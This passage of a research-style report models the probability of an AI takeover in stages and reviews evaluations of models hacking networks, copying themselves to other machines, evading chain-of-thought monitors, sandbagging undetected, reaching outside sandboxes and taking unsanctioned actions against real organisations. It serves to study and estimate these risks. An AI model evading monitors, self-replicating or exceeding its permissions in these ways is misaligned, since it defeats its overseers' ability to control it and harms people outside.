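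Some experimental evidence suggests that AI components fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference. The missions tested whether agents kept to set rules, not whether a monitor would spot a rogue AI, so the 90% figure doesn't apply directly to monitors. The result is still a good reason not to count two copies of one model as independent monitors.

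A defender needs only one alarm to go off, and correlation between alarms makes that less likely. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example of two events that each have a 5% chance of happening. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 9.75% and the chance of both would be 0.25%. With the example's correlation, the chance of at least one falls to 8.3% and the chance of both rises to 1.7%. If the events are alarms, the correlation reduces the defender's protection even though each alarm is as sensitive as before.

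When analysts don't know how the stages depend on each other, they can calculate only a wide range from the averages. For two stages with an average of 60% each, the chance of passing both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. For five stages at 48%, it could be from zero to 48%. The 2.5% in the example is one value in that range. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow such ranges by measuring how often components succeed or fail together. On data from a four-stage system, increasing the number of measurements from 10 to 14 raised the guaranteed minimum reliability from about 25% to 41%.

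Published staged models differ in how well they account for dependence between stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* defines each stage's probability as conditional on the earlier stages, so multiplying the probabilities is correct in principle. Its biological model uses separate figures for attackers of different skill, because a team that completes one kind of laboratory work is more likely to complete the next. Its cyber model ignores the correlation between stages. In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, the agent's capability affects four of the five stages and the quality of monitoring affects two. The paper acknowledges that the real dependence could be stronger, for instance if one misconfiguration weakened isolation, credentials and monitoring together.

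Dependence between stages can also lower the AI's chance of completing the chain. If passing one stage makes the developer suspicious, the next becomes harder, and multiplying the average chances of passing each stage gives too high a result.

### A Markov chain with two end states

A Markov chain is a standard way to combine these pieces. It has a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, where the next move depends only on the current state. Here the states are the five stages and two end states, "completed" and "caught", which the AI cannot leave. The table follows from three probabilities, which are the same at every stage: the AI moves forward with probability 0.48, stays where it is with probability 0.32, and gets caught with probability 0.20.

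| Stage | Chance of getting this far | Chance of getting caught here | Chance of completing the chain from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 29.4% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 20.8% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 49.8% | 14.7% | 35.2% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 10.3% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 24.8% | 7.3% | 70.6% |

The average campaign lasts about four attempts, and campaigns that complete the chain take about seven on average. The same method works when the stages have different probabilities or when the AI can fall back to an earlier stage. If Q is the matrix of probabilities for moving between unfinished stages and I is the identity matrix, then (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the average number of attempts at each stage.

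The model needs a "caught" state to estimate the attacker's chance of success. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) describes a network intrusion as a Markov chain in which the end state is the attacker's goal. This kind of chain always reaches an end state eventually, so if the goal is the only one, the attacker is certain to succeed. Such a model can estimate how long an attack will take, but not whether the defender will stop it.

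A Markov chain also has no memory beyond its current state, so anything in the past that affects the future has to be part of that state. Outkin and colleagues give the example of a defender who counts detections across all attacks and overhauls the system when the count reaches a threshold. Valizadeh and van Dijk handle this kind of problem by including the number of observed moves in the state.

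If the monitor may be broken, the model similarly has one set of five stages for a working monitor and another for a broken one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that monitoring is down for the whole campaign, and that d is 0.2 otherwise. With unlimited attempts, the AI has a 17.5% chance of completing the chain if monitoring works and always completes it if monitoring is down. The overall chance is therefore 0.9 × 17.5% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 26%.

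## What have published staged models found, and can their numbers be trusted?

Three published staged models give their numbers in enough detail to check. In one, an AI agent escapes and attacks an outside organisation by itself. In the other two, human attackers use AI. Each model needs a probability for every stage, and nearly all of these are judgements because hardly anyone has measured them. For one kind of attack, multiplying stage estimates gives a success rate of 8.4%, but the measured end-to-end rate is 60%.

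### A ranking built into the equations

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* comes closest to describing a takeover attempt, although it covers harm to only one outside organisation. The researchers simulated 100,000 runs under each of four sets of security controls. For each run, the program drew random values for the agent's capability, the pressure to score well, the difficulty of the task and the strength of four controls, then used them to calculate a probability for each of five stages, from cheating on the task to avoiding detection. A run counts as an incident only if the agent passes all five.

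| Security controls | Simulated incident rate | Compared with weak controls |
|---|---|---|
| All four weak | 2.50% | 100% |
| Strong network isolation, the rest weak | 1.87% | 75% |
| Strong monitoring, the rest weak | 1.09% | 44% |
| All four strong ("layered") | 0.30% | 12% |

The researchers chose the inputs and the equations by judgement. They warn that the percentages mean something only within the model, and they use them to compare controls, not to forecast incidents. Even as a comparison, the table needs care. Monitoring seems to help far more than isolation, but this is largely because isolation appears in one of the five equations and monitoring in two:

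log-odds of escaping containment = −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness

log-odds of keeping access = −2.4 + 1.4 × capability + 1.1 × monitoring weakness

log-odds of avoiding detection = −1.4 + 2.3 × monitoring weakness + 1.2 × authorisation weakness

(The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero when p is 50% and rises with p.)

With every other input at its average, strong isolation lowers the chance of escape by about a third, from 53% to 36%. Strong monitoring makes cuts of about the same proportion at two stages, lowering the chance of keeping access from 32% to 22% and the chance of avoiding detection from 75% to 49%. Monitoring has the larger overall effect because it acts at two stages instead of one.

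Giving monitoring two stages is defensible, since an alarm can lead someone to cancel an agent's access. But isolation arguably also makes it harder for an agent to keep access, and the researchers left that out. The model therefore assumes that monitoring ranks above isolation, so the ranking gives a developer no independent reason to prefer monitoring.

The researchers tested their results by multiplying every coefficient by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25, and repeated this 300 times. Weak controls always gave the highest incident rate and layered controls the lowest. This was to be expected, because strengthening a control always lowers the agent's chances in this model, and no factor between 0.75 and 1.25 can reverse that. Layered controls are stronger than weak ones on all four counts, so only random variation between runs could have changed the order.

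The test is more informative about the size of the benefit. Layered controls cut the incident rate by between 74% and 98%, with a median of 87%. The paper doesn't report how often monitoring still beat isolation. The test also kept the model's structure fixed, with the same five stages, the same controls acting on each, and one attempt at every stage. Adding retries or a shared cause of failure could change the results more than changing a coefficient by 25% does.

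Capability had the strongest correlation with incidents, but it also appears in four of the five equations. The abstract lists authorisation among the most influential weaknesses, but it ranks last of the seven inputs in the results.

To check whether their 2.50% was plausible, the researchers compared it with an earlier experiment in which Denison and colleagues gave language models escalating opportunities to tamper with their own rewards. The models tampered with their rewards in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. The simulated rate is 18 times as high, and the experiment had no network to break out of. The researchers partly acknowledge this difference when they call the settings "not equivalent". The comparison offers little support for either figure.

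A rate per run is also hard to interpret without a definition of a run. The July 2026 incident that inspired the model involved about 1,200 agents. If each agent counted as one run, layered controls would still leave an expected 3.6 incidents.

### Asking experts for the numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, chose their inputs more carefully. They built nine models of human attackers who use AI, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states conducting espionage. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They estimated the chance of success from a chain of ATT&CK tactics. They included a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack, which avoids the mistake of treating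 optional steps as requirements.

For each scenario, the team first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using incident reports and an expert's review. Experts then estimated how the baseline would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. The team connected the estimates in a Bayesian network, which records how the probability of each event depends on others. They then drew values at random from the experts' ranges many times to get a spread of possible annual damage for each scenario.

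Collecting estimates seriously limited the study. One scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of security specialist.

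The ransomware scenario allowed a comparison between human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of passing each tactic were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the team combined all the estimates, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the simulated ones, despite the close agreement on the chance of passing each tactic.

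The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues say the decrease is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the very large losses from the average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the AI systems they assessed are now a year old.

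The treatment of detection matters more for a model of takeover. The team left ATT&CK's "defence evasion" tactic out of the ransomware chain because the estimates for the other tactics already included the risk of getting caught. Each estimate is therefore the chance that an attempt works and nobody stops it, and it doesn't show which failures were detected. Without that information, nobody can calculate what an attacker gains by trying again, or how much improving detection would help.

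Each expert estimated the attacker's chance of passing a tactic, assuming the attacker had passed the previous one. Multiplying these estimates is correct if an attacker can pass a tactic only after passing all the earlier ones. Real intrusions are less orderly, and an attacker may use the same tactic several times. The experts had to combine all those uses into one number, which the team acknowledges is difficult.

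The baseline for the ransomware scenario shows how uncertain the method's estimates are. The low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles of each estimate.

| Tactic | What the attacker does | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing system | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Execution | Runs malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation | Gains an administrator's rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
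| Discovery | Finds the valuable systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Lateral movement | Moves to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collection | Gathers files worth stealing | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Command and control | Stays in contact with the malicious code | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Exfiltration | Sends the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Impact | Encrypts the victim's data | 60% | 80% | 90% |

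The most likely values multiply to 6.4%, the low values to 0.1%, and the high values to 43%. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction unless their errors are related. They may well be, because a firm with weaker security than the experts imagined would be easier to attack at every step.

### One attack, two probabilities

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* borrowed seven of those estimates for its own model of an attacker who takes over a company's network. It omits discovery and command and control, without which the product is

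0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

The same paper gives a second figure, 0.60, for what it describes as the same quantity. This is the success rate of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, which completed the whole attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten runs. The researchers call the sevenfold gap between the two figures an unresolved question.

If the true success rate were 8.4%, six or more successes in ten runs would happen about once in 18,000 sets of ten, so chance can't explain the gap. But the size of the gap depends on which test is used. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs in an earlier evaluation, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two. Success rates also rose with the number of tokens the models could use, with no sign of levelling off, so there is no single measured rate to compare with the product.

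The paper's explanation is that the stage estimates describe a ransomware attack, whereas the test ends with the takeover of a network. The researchers tried other values for lateral movement and exfiltration, the two stages they thought this difference affected most, and the product ranged only from about 0.05 to 0.12.

A more basic mismatch is that the 0.084 describes people working without AI. Murray and colleagues meant these figures as a baseline for measuring AI's contribution, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares them with the performance of a frontier model. The experts' uncertainty is too small to account for the difference, since the product is only 0.45 even with all seven estimates at their high values.

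The two figures also cover different stages. The test gives the model a way into the network, so the 60% chance of initial access doesn't apply, and the test doesn't require the model to encrypt anything for ransom. Leaving out those two stages raises the product of the stage probabilities from 0.084 to 0.17.

Retries could account for most of the remaining gap. If the attacker gets two independent attempts at each of the other five stages and nobody notices a failure, the chance of passing each stage rises. For example, execution goes from 50% to 75% and privilege escalation from 70% to 91%. The product for the five stages is then 0.58, almost the same as the measured rate. This doesn't prove that retries are the explanation, but it shows that the gap could arise without large errors in the stage estimates.

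Detection may also contribute to the gap. The ransomware estimates include the chance that the victim's security stops the attacker, but the 0.60 does not if nobody was defending the test network. A 25% chance of detection at each of seven stages would be enough on its own to produce a sevenfold gap.

The 0.084 figure is roughly what experts expect from human criminals who attack a defended firm once, while 0.60 is what a particular AI model achieved from a favourable starting position. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the lower one is a mistake. A rogue AI inside its developer's systems would fit neither case, since it might start with legitimate access but face much better monitoring than a small firm can afford.

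The researchers used the 0.60 to estimate the extra damage that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could cause. Their total was $67.9 billion a year, of which $18 billion came from the two kinds of attack that use this figure. With 0.084 instead, the $18 billion would shrink to about $2.5 billion and the total to about $52 billion. The total would shrink proportionally less because most of it comes from phishing and other mass attacks. But it is still not very reliable, because the researchers describe all these inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. They also chose the baseline figures for ten kinds of attack so that the damage would add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of the annual cost of cybercrime that could be several times too high or too low.

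### Do long chains push estimates down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that staged estimates tend to come out too low. *The multiple stage fallacy* defines the error as listing the stages on the way to an outcome, assigning each a probability and multiplying them to get a small number. His example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six things that Donald Trump needed to do to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Six stages at even odds give a chance of 1.6%, but Trump won the nomination.

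*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes one of Yudkowsky's objections, that people estimating later stages don't properly imagine the earlier ones having succeeded. A forecaster who thinks Trump is unlikely to win the early contests should, when estimating the later ones, picture a world in which he has won them and is evidently a stronger candidate than expected. Similarly, a rogue AI that has already copied its weights out of a closely guarded data centre is evidently more capable than expected, and estimates for the later stages should reflect that.

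The other objection is that analysts who have read about overconfidence may hesitate to give a stage a high probability, even when it is warranted. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* breaks this down into roughly an 80% chance of getting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the party convention. An analyst who never goes above 80% for any stage will put a chain of five stages at no more than 33%, ten stages at 11% and 20 stages at 1%, whatever the stages are.

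*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* seems to contain an example of this. Besides multiplying stage estimates, the researchers directly set a baseline success rate for each kind of attack. The two sets of figures agree for short chains of stages but differ for long ones.

| Kind of attack | Stages below 100% | Product of the stages | Success rate set directly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 2 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 1 |
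| Business email fraud | 3 | 0.168 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Ransomware against small firms | 6 | 0.037 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Takeover of a company network | 7 | 0.084 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Attack through unknown software flaws | 7 | 0.014 | 0.20 | 14 |
| Strategic attack on a whole country | 7 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 24 |

For the takeover of a company network, both figures describe attackers without AI, so AI's help can't explain the gap between them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the directly set rates to fit the $500 billion total, and nobody knows whether those rates are more accurate. Still, the same researchers gave two very different answers to the same question, and the difference appeared only when they divided the attack into many steps.

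The objection about earlier stages applies less to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, because its equations link the stages through the agent's capability. With every input at its average, multiplying the five stage probabilities gives 2.1% under weak controls. The simulation, which lets the inputs vary, gives 2.5%. The correction is small, but its size depends on how much the researchers assumed agents differ in capability.

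Defenders of staged estimates can reply that multiplication isn't a fallacy, since the requirements remain whether or not anyone multiplies their probabilities. People also make the opposite mistake of overestimating the chance that many steps will all succeed. Farnam Street's *Mental Model* quotes a 1974 observation by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that a complex system with many essential parts can easily fail even when each part is reliable. The page uses this to explain why people are too optimistic about projects. A takeover would be a very large project, and if it needed ten steps and the AI had a 90% chance at each, it would succeed only 35% of the time. On this view, leaving out required steps, such as those between escape and power, is as bad as adding unnecessary ones.

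*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a similar pitfall with alternative routes, where listing many ways an event could happen can inflate its estimated probability. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If the true figure for each is 5%, the chance drops to 40%. If all ten depend on a skill that the AI has only a 10% chance of possessing, the chance can't exceed 10%, however many routes the analyst adds.

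One way to test a staged model is to split its stages into smaller ones and check whether the total probability changes. Suppose an analyst gives each of five stages a 48% chance, for a total of 2.5%, and then splits every stage in two. Each new stage should have a chance of about 69%, because 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.48. If the analyst gives each new stage about 48% instead, the total falls to 0.06%, about 40 times lower. The estimate then depends on how many stages the analyst lists, even though the AI and the defences against it are the same.

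### The same dispute over nuclear terrorism

Two researchers estimated the risk of nuclear terrorism in stages well before anyone applied the method to AI, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Matthew Bunn of Harvard University worked through an example that gave a 29% chance of a terrorist nuclear attack within ten years. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), political scientist John Mueller of Ohio State University listed 20 tasks that a terrorist group would have to complete. If the group had a 50% chance of success at each task, which Mueller considered too generous to the terrorists, its chance of completing them all would be about one in a million. If its chance at each task were one in three, the overall chance would be about one in 3.5 billion.

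Mueller's figures apply to one group making one attempt, while Bunn's covers the whole world for a decade and allows for several groups, repeated attempts and more than one way of getting nuclear material. But this difference explains only a small part of the disagreement, because at one in a million per attempt, terrorists would have to try about 360,000 times in ten years to reach Bunn's 29%.

Most of the rest comes from the number of tasks and the odds at each. If the chance of completing each of Mueller's 20 tasks were 90% instead of 50%, the group would succeed 12% of the time. At 95%, it would succeed 36% of the time. Even odds might be fair for a randomly chosen group that has just decided to build a bomb. They are harder to defend for the later tasks, because a group that has already obtained the material, found people who can work with it and kept the plan secret has shown that it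 is more capable than most.

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb in the 20 years since Bunn's paper, but this does little to settle the matter. If the risk had stayed at 29% a decade, there would still have been about a 50% chance of no attack, while on Mueller's figures that outcome was practically certain. Two decades without an attack therefore favour Mueller by a factor of only about two, in a dispute where the estimates differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Researchers can't run a trial of nuclear terrorism to get better evidence, but they can at least give an AI model some of the earlier stages of a takeover in a sealed environment and count how often it gets through.

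## How far do current AI systems get, stage by stage and end to end?

The strongest AI models can now take over a well-secured test network from start to finish without human help. Slightly older models can break into a weakly protected machine and set up a working copy of a model there. No human defender was trying to stop them in either case, so the results provide evidence about the success probability p but very little about the detection probability d. None of these tests covers the whole chain from evading the developer's monitoring to gaining influence.

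### Taking over a network

AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with separate areas for office work, administration and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that automatically looks for malicious activity on each machine. AISI did not plant a way in. The AI starts on a machine connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems, and has to gain control of the research area. AISI spent five months building the test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

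AISI announced on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. The table compares this with results on AISI's two earlier networks: The Last Ones, which imitates a small company network, and Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site.

| Test network | Reported | Model | Complete takeovers | Who was defending |
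|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automatic protection software, no people |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | The same |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | The same |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Nobody |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Nobody |
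| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Nobody |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Nobody |

Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20. A mistake in the network's router also helped the models by letting them reach protected systems without first taking over the outer machines, and AISI had switched off one of Windows's built-in protections for technical reasons. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and bigger budgets or better supporting software could raise them.

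The network's lack of a security team matters more than any of this. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). Because a model on an undefended network can retry without risk of detection, a high score partly measures how long it could keep trying.

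Speed would matter much more if a defender were present. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance (an invented figure) each hour of noticing the intruder and ending the run. A 15.4-hour run would escape notice 45% of the time and a 42.6-hour run only 11%, even though both models succeeded in every run they completed.

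### Average progress and complete takeovers

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps (69%) but completed all 32 in only 30% of its runs.

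The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, a little over halfway. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The right measure depends on how much a partial success is worth to the attacker. If only complete control counts, Opus 4.6 achieved nothing, but a real intruder that got halfway might still have some passwords and control a few machines.

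A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs. According to the research group Epoch AI, this is the version Anthropic released to selected outside partners. Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but a small gain at each step could explain it. If all 32 steps were equally hard, the model would need to pass each one 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of runs, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. A test of separate skills might barely show that difference.

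The steps probably aren't equally hard, though. If they were, a model that finished 30% of its runs would average about 18 steps, not 22. The failed runs in April got further than equal difficulty would predict, which suggests that a few hard steps well into the attack stopped most of them. A defender would want to know which steps these were, but the average doesn't show that.

AISI's networks also test only one kind of hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gives results for 226 separate challenges built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed 62% of these challenges, even though it took over Zero Energy in every completed run.

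### Making working copies

To survive outside its developer's systems, a rogue AI has to set up a working copy of itself on a machine it has broken into. The most complete test of this is Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026. The researchers told an agent to break into another machine, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Each target had one easily exploited security flaw and no defences.

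The published rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The last column of the table counts refusals as failures, which makes some rates much lower.

| Model carrying out the attack | Successes, refusals left out | Successes, refusals counted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
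| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Their weights are public, so the researchers could run them on their own machines. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights and copied Qwen's instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore how often it could break in and install a model when given the weights, not how often a Claude model could steal its own weights from Anthropic.

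The larger Qwen model gained administrator control of the target in 64% of runs. The second agent, which it had started to do the copying, found the model files in 26% of runs, and 19% ended with a working copy. The largest loss came at the handoff between agents: the second agent found the files in only 41% of the runs where the first had gained control, while 73% of the runs that found the files produced a working copy. Opus 4.6 did everything as a single agent, so some of its advantage may come from this difference in setup.

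The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. Each attempt started from a working copy on the previous machine, and the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts on the second machine and 6% on the third. With one attempt per machine, that implies about a one in 1,000 chance of copying itself to all three. But in a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself to three machines in a row, starting in Canada and spreading to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

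That demonstration shows it can happen but doesn't give a success rate. The researchers supplied machines with suitable chips and directed each copy to its next target. A rogue AI would have to find such machines itself, and a frontier model needs far more hardware than the single chip that ran Qwen3.6-27B. No one tried to remove the copies, so the experiment didn't test persistence.

Earlier work tested these skills separately. According to the Palisade paper's summary, Pan and colleagues got an older Qwen model to copy itself in 70% of attempts in 2025, when it already had access to the target. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task in AISI's RepliBench, from the same year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A success rate of 6.7% per try is enough to reach even odds over ten tries.

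AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success rates on replication tasks rising from under 5% in early tests to over 60% by 2025. The tests didn't require models to perform the skills one after another, so these rates show how quickly the separate skills improved, not how likely a complete escape is.

A rogue AI whose weights are already public can skip the exfiltration stage, and open models are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

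### Getting past a monitor

Before it can do any of this, an agent inside a developer's systems has to work out its situation and avoid the people and programs watching it. In April 2026, AISI described putting the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

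OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model's September release, has newer evidence on how well models can evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

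These results measure ability, since OpenAI had asked for the evasion. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would exclude much of what a takeover requires.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, as the monitor in their 400 simulated cases. It read the record only after the agent had finished, so it could catch misbehaviour but not stop it. The results still varied a good deal between models of similar ability. Gemini 3 Pro got away with more misbehaviour than GPT-5.2, which the researchers attribute to differences in how well the models evaded the monitor. If that is right, an analyst has to measure d for each model rather than estimate it from general capability.

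### Money and influence

Identity checks are still the documented obstacle to AI agents acquiring money. Agents repeatedly failed them in the evaluations that *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* draws on. Current models might do better, so those results are weak evidence that the checks will remain a barrier.

A median run in the network tests cost $168, so a dozen attempts at Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 with a rented model. Lack of money is therefore unlikely to limit an AI to one attempt if it has any account at all.

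The best experimental evidence on influence comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is strong evidence that an AI can change what people think and get them to donate some money, but controlling an institution would require many people to keep cooperating, including some whose jobs involve checking what they are told.

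A test in July 2026 shows how such a check can work. An AI agent used several invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* on the case warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the attempts it found.

### Would a model begin?

A model that can complete every stage is harmless if it never tries. The decision to begin is therefore a stage of its own, and the probability of a takeover is the probability of that decision multiplied by the probability of completing the later stages once the model has begun. Researchers have started to measure something close to the first probability by giving models an ordinary task and an opportunity to exceed their permissions.

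The newest such test is Siren, which Anthropic published in November 2026. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving Claude models routine jobs in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful to the job left outside. The weaknesses are easy to find, so the test measures whether a model will use them. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

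A model that reaches outside its sandbox may do no more than look. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives separate rates for misuse, where the model used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of its task allowed. Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models did this in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules in the instructions, the recent models reached outside it in about 2% of cases or fewer.

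The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In 43% to 67% of scenarios, the four recent models' reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. Anthropic doesn't know whether the recent models behaved better because of their training or because they detected signs of a test. If they behave well only when they detect such signs, they would do worse in real use.

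Even a low rate matters when a company runs many agents. If a model misuses an opportunity 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent opportunities. Siren's scenarios are much more tempting than most real work, so the rate per ordinary task should be far lower, but a large company gives its agents many tasks.

Other recent tests of GPT-6 Astra gave results that seem to conflict but can both be true. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found that Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra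 and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. These rates count completed attacks, so a more capable model will score higher even if it is no more willing to try.

AISI's July incident was unplanned. While comparing two test networks, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) included such actions, as did one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

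The rate for Mythos 5 is hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of a single line of activity. In some runs, a mistake in the agent's instructions also led it to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since agents with correct instructions sometimes acted the same way. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

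In Siren and the July runs, the agents were trying to finish assigned jobs. Breaking rules to finish a job is common, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in another AISI study did it at times. A takeover would require a model to pursue its own goal, or take an assigned one to an extreme, over weeks of separate steps. These tests don't measure how likely that is, but they show that the lack of an instruction is no longer a good reason to put the probability of the first stage near zero.

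### What has changed since February 2026

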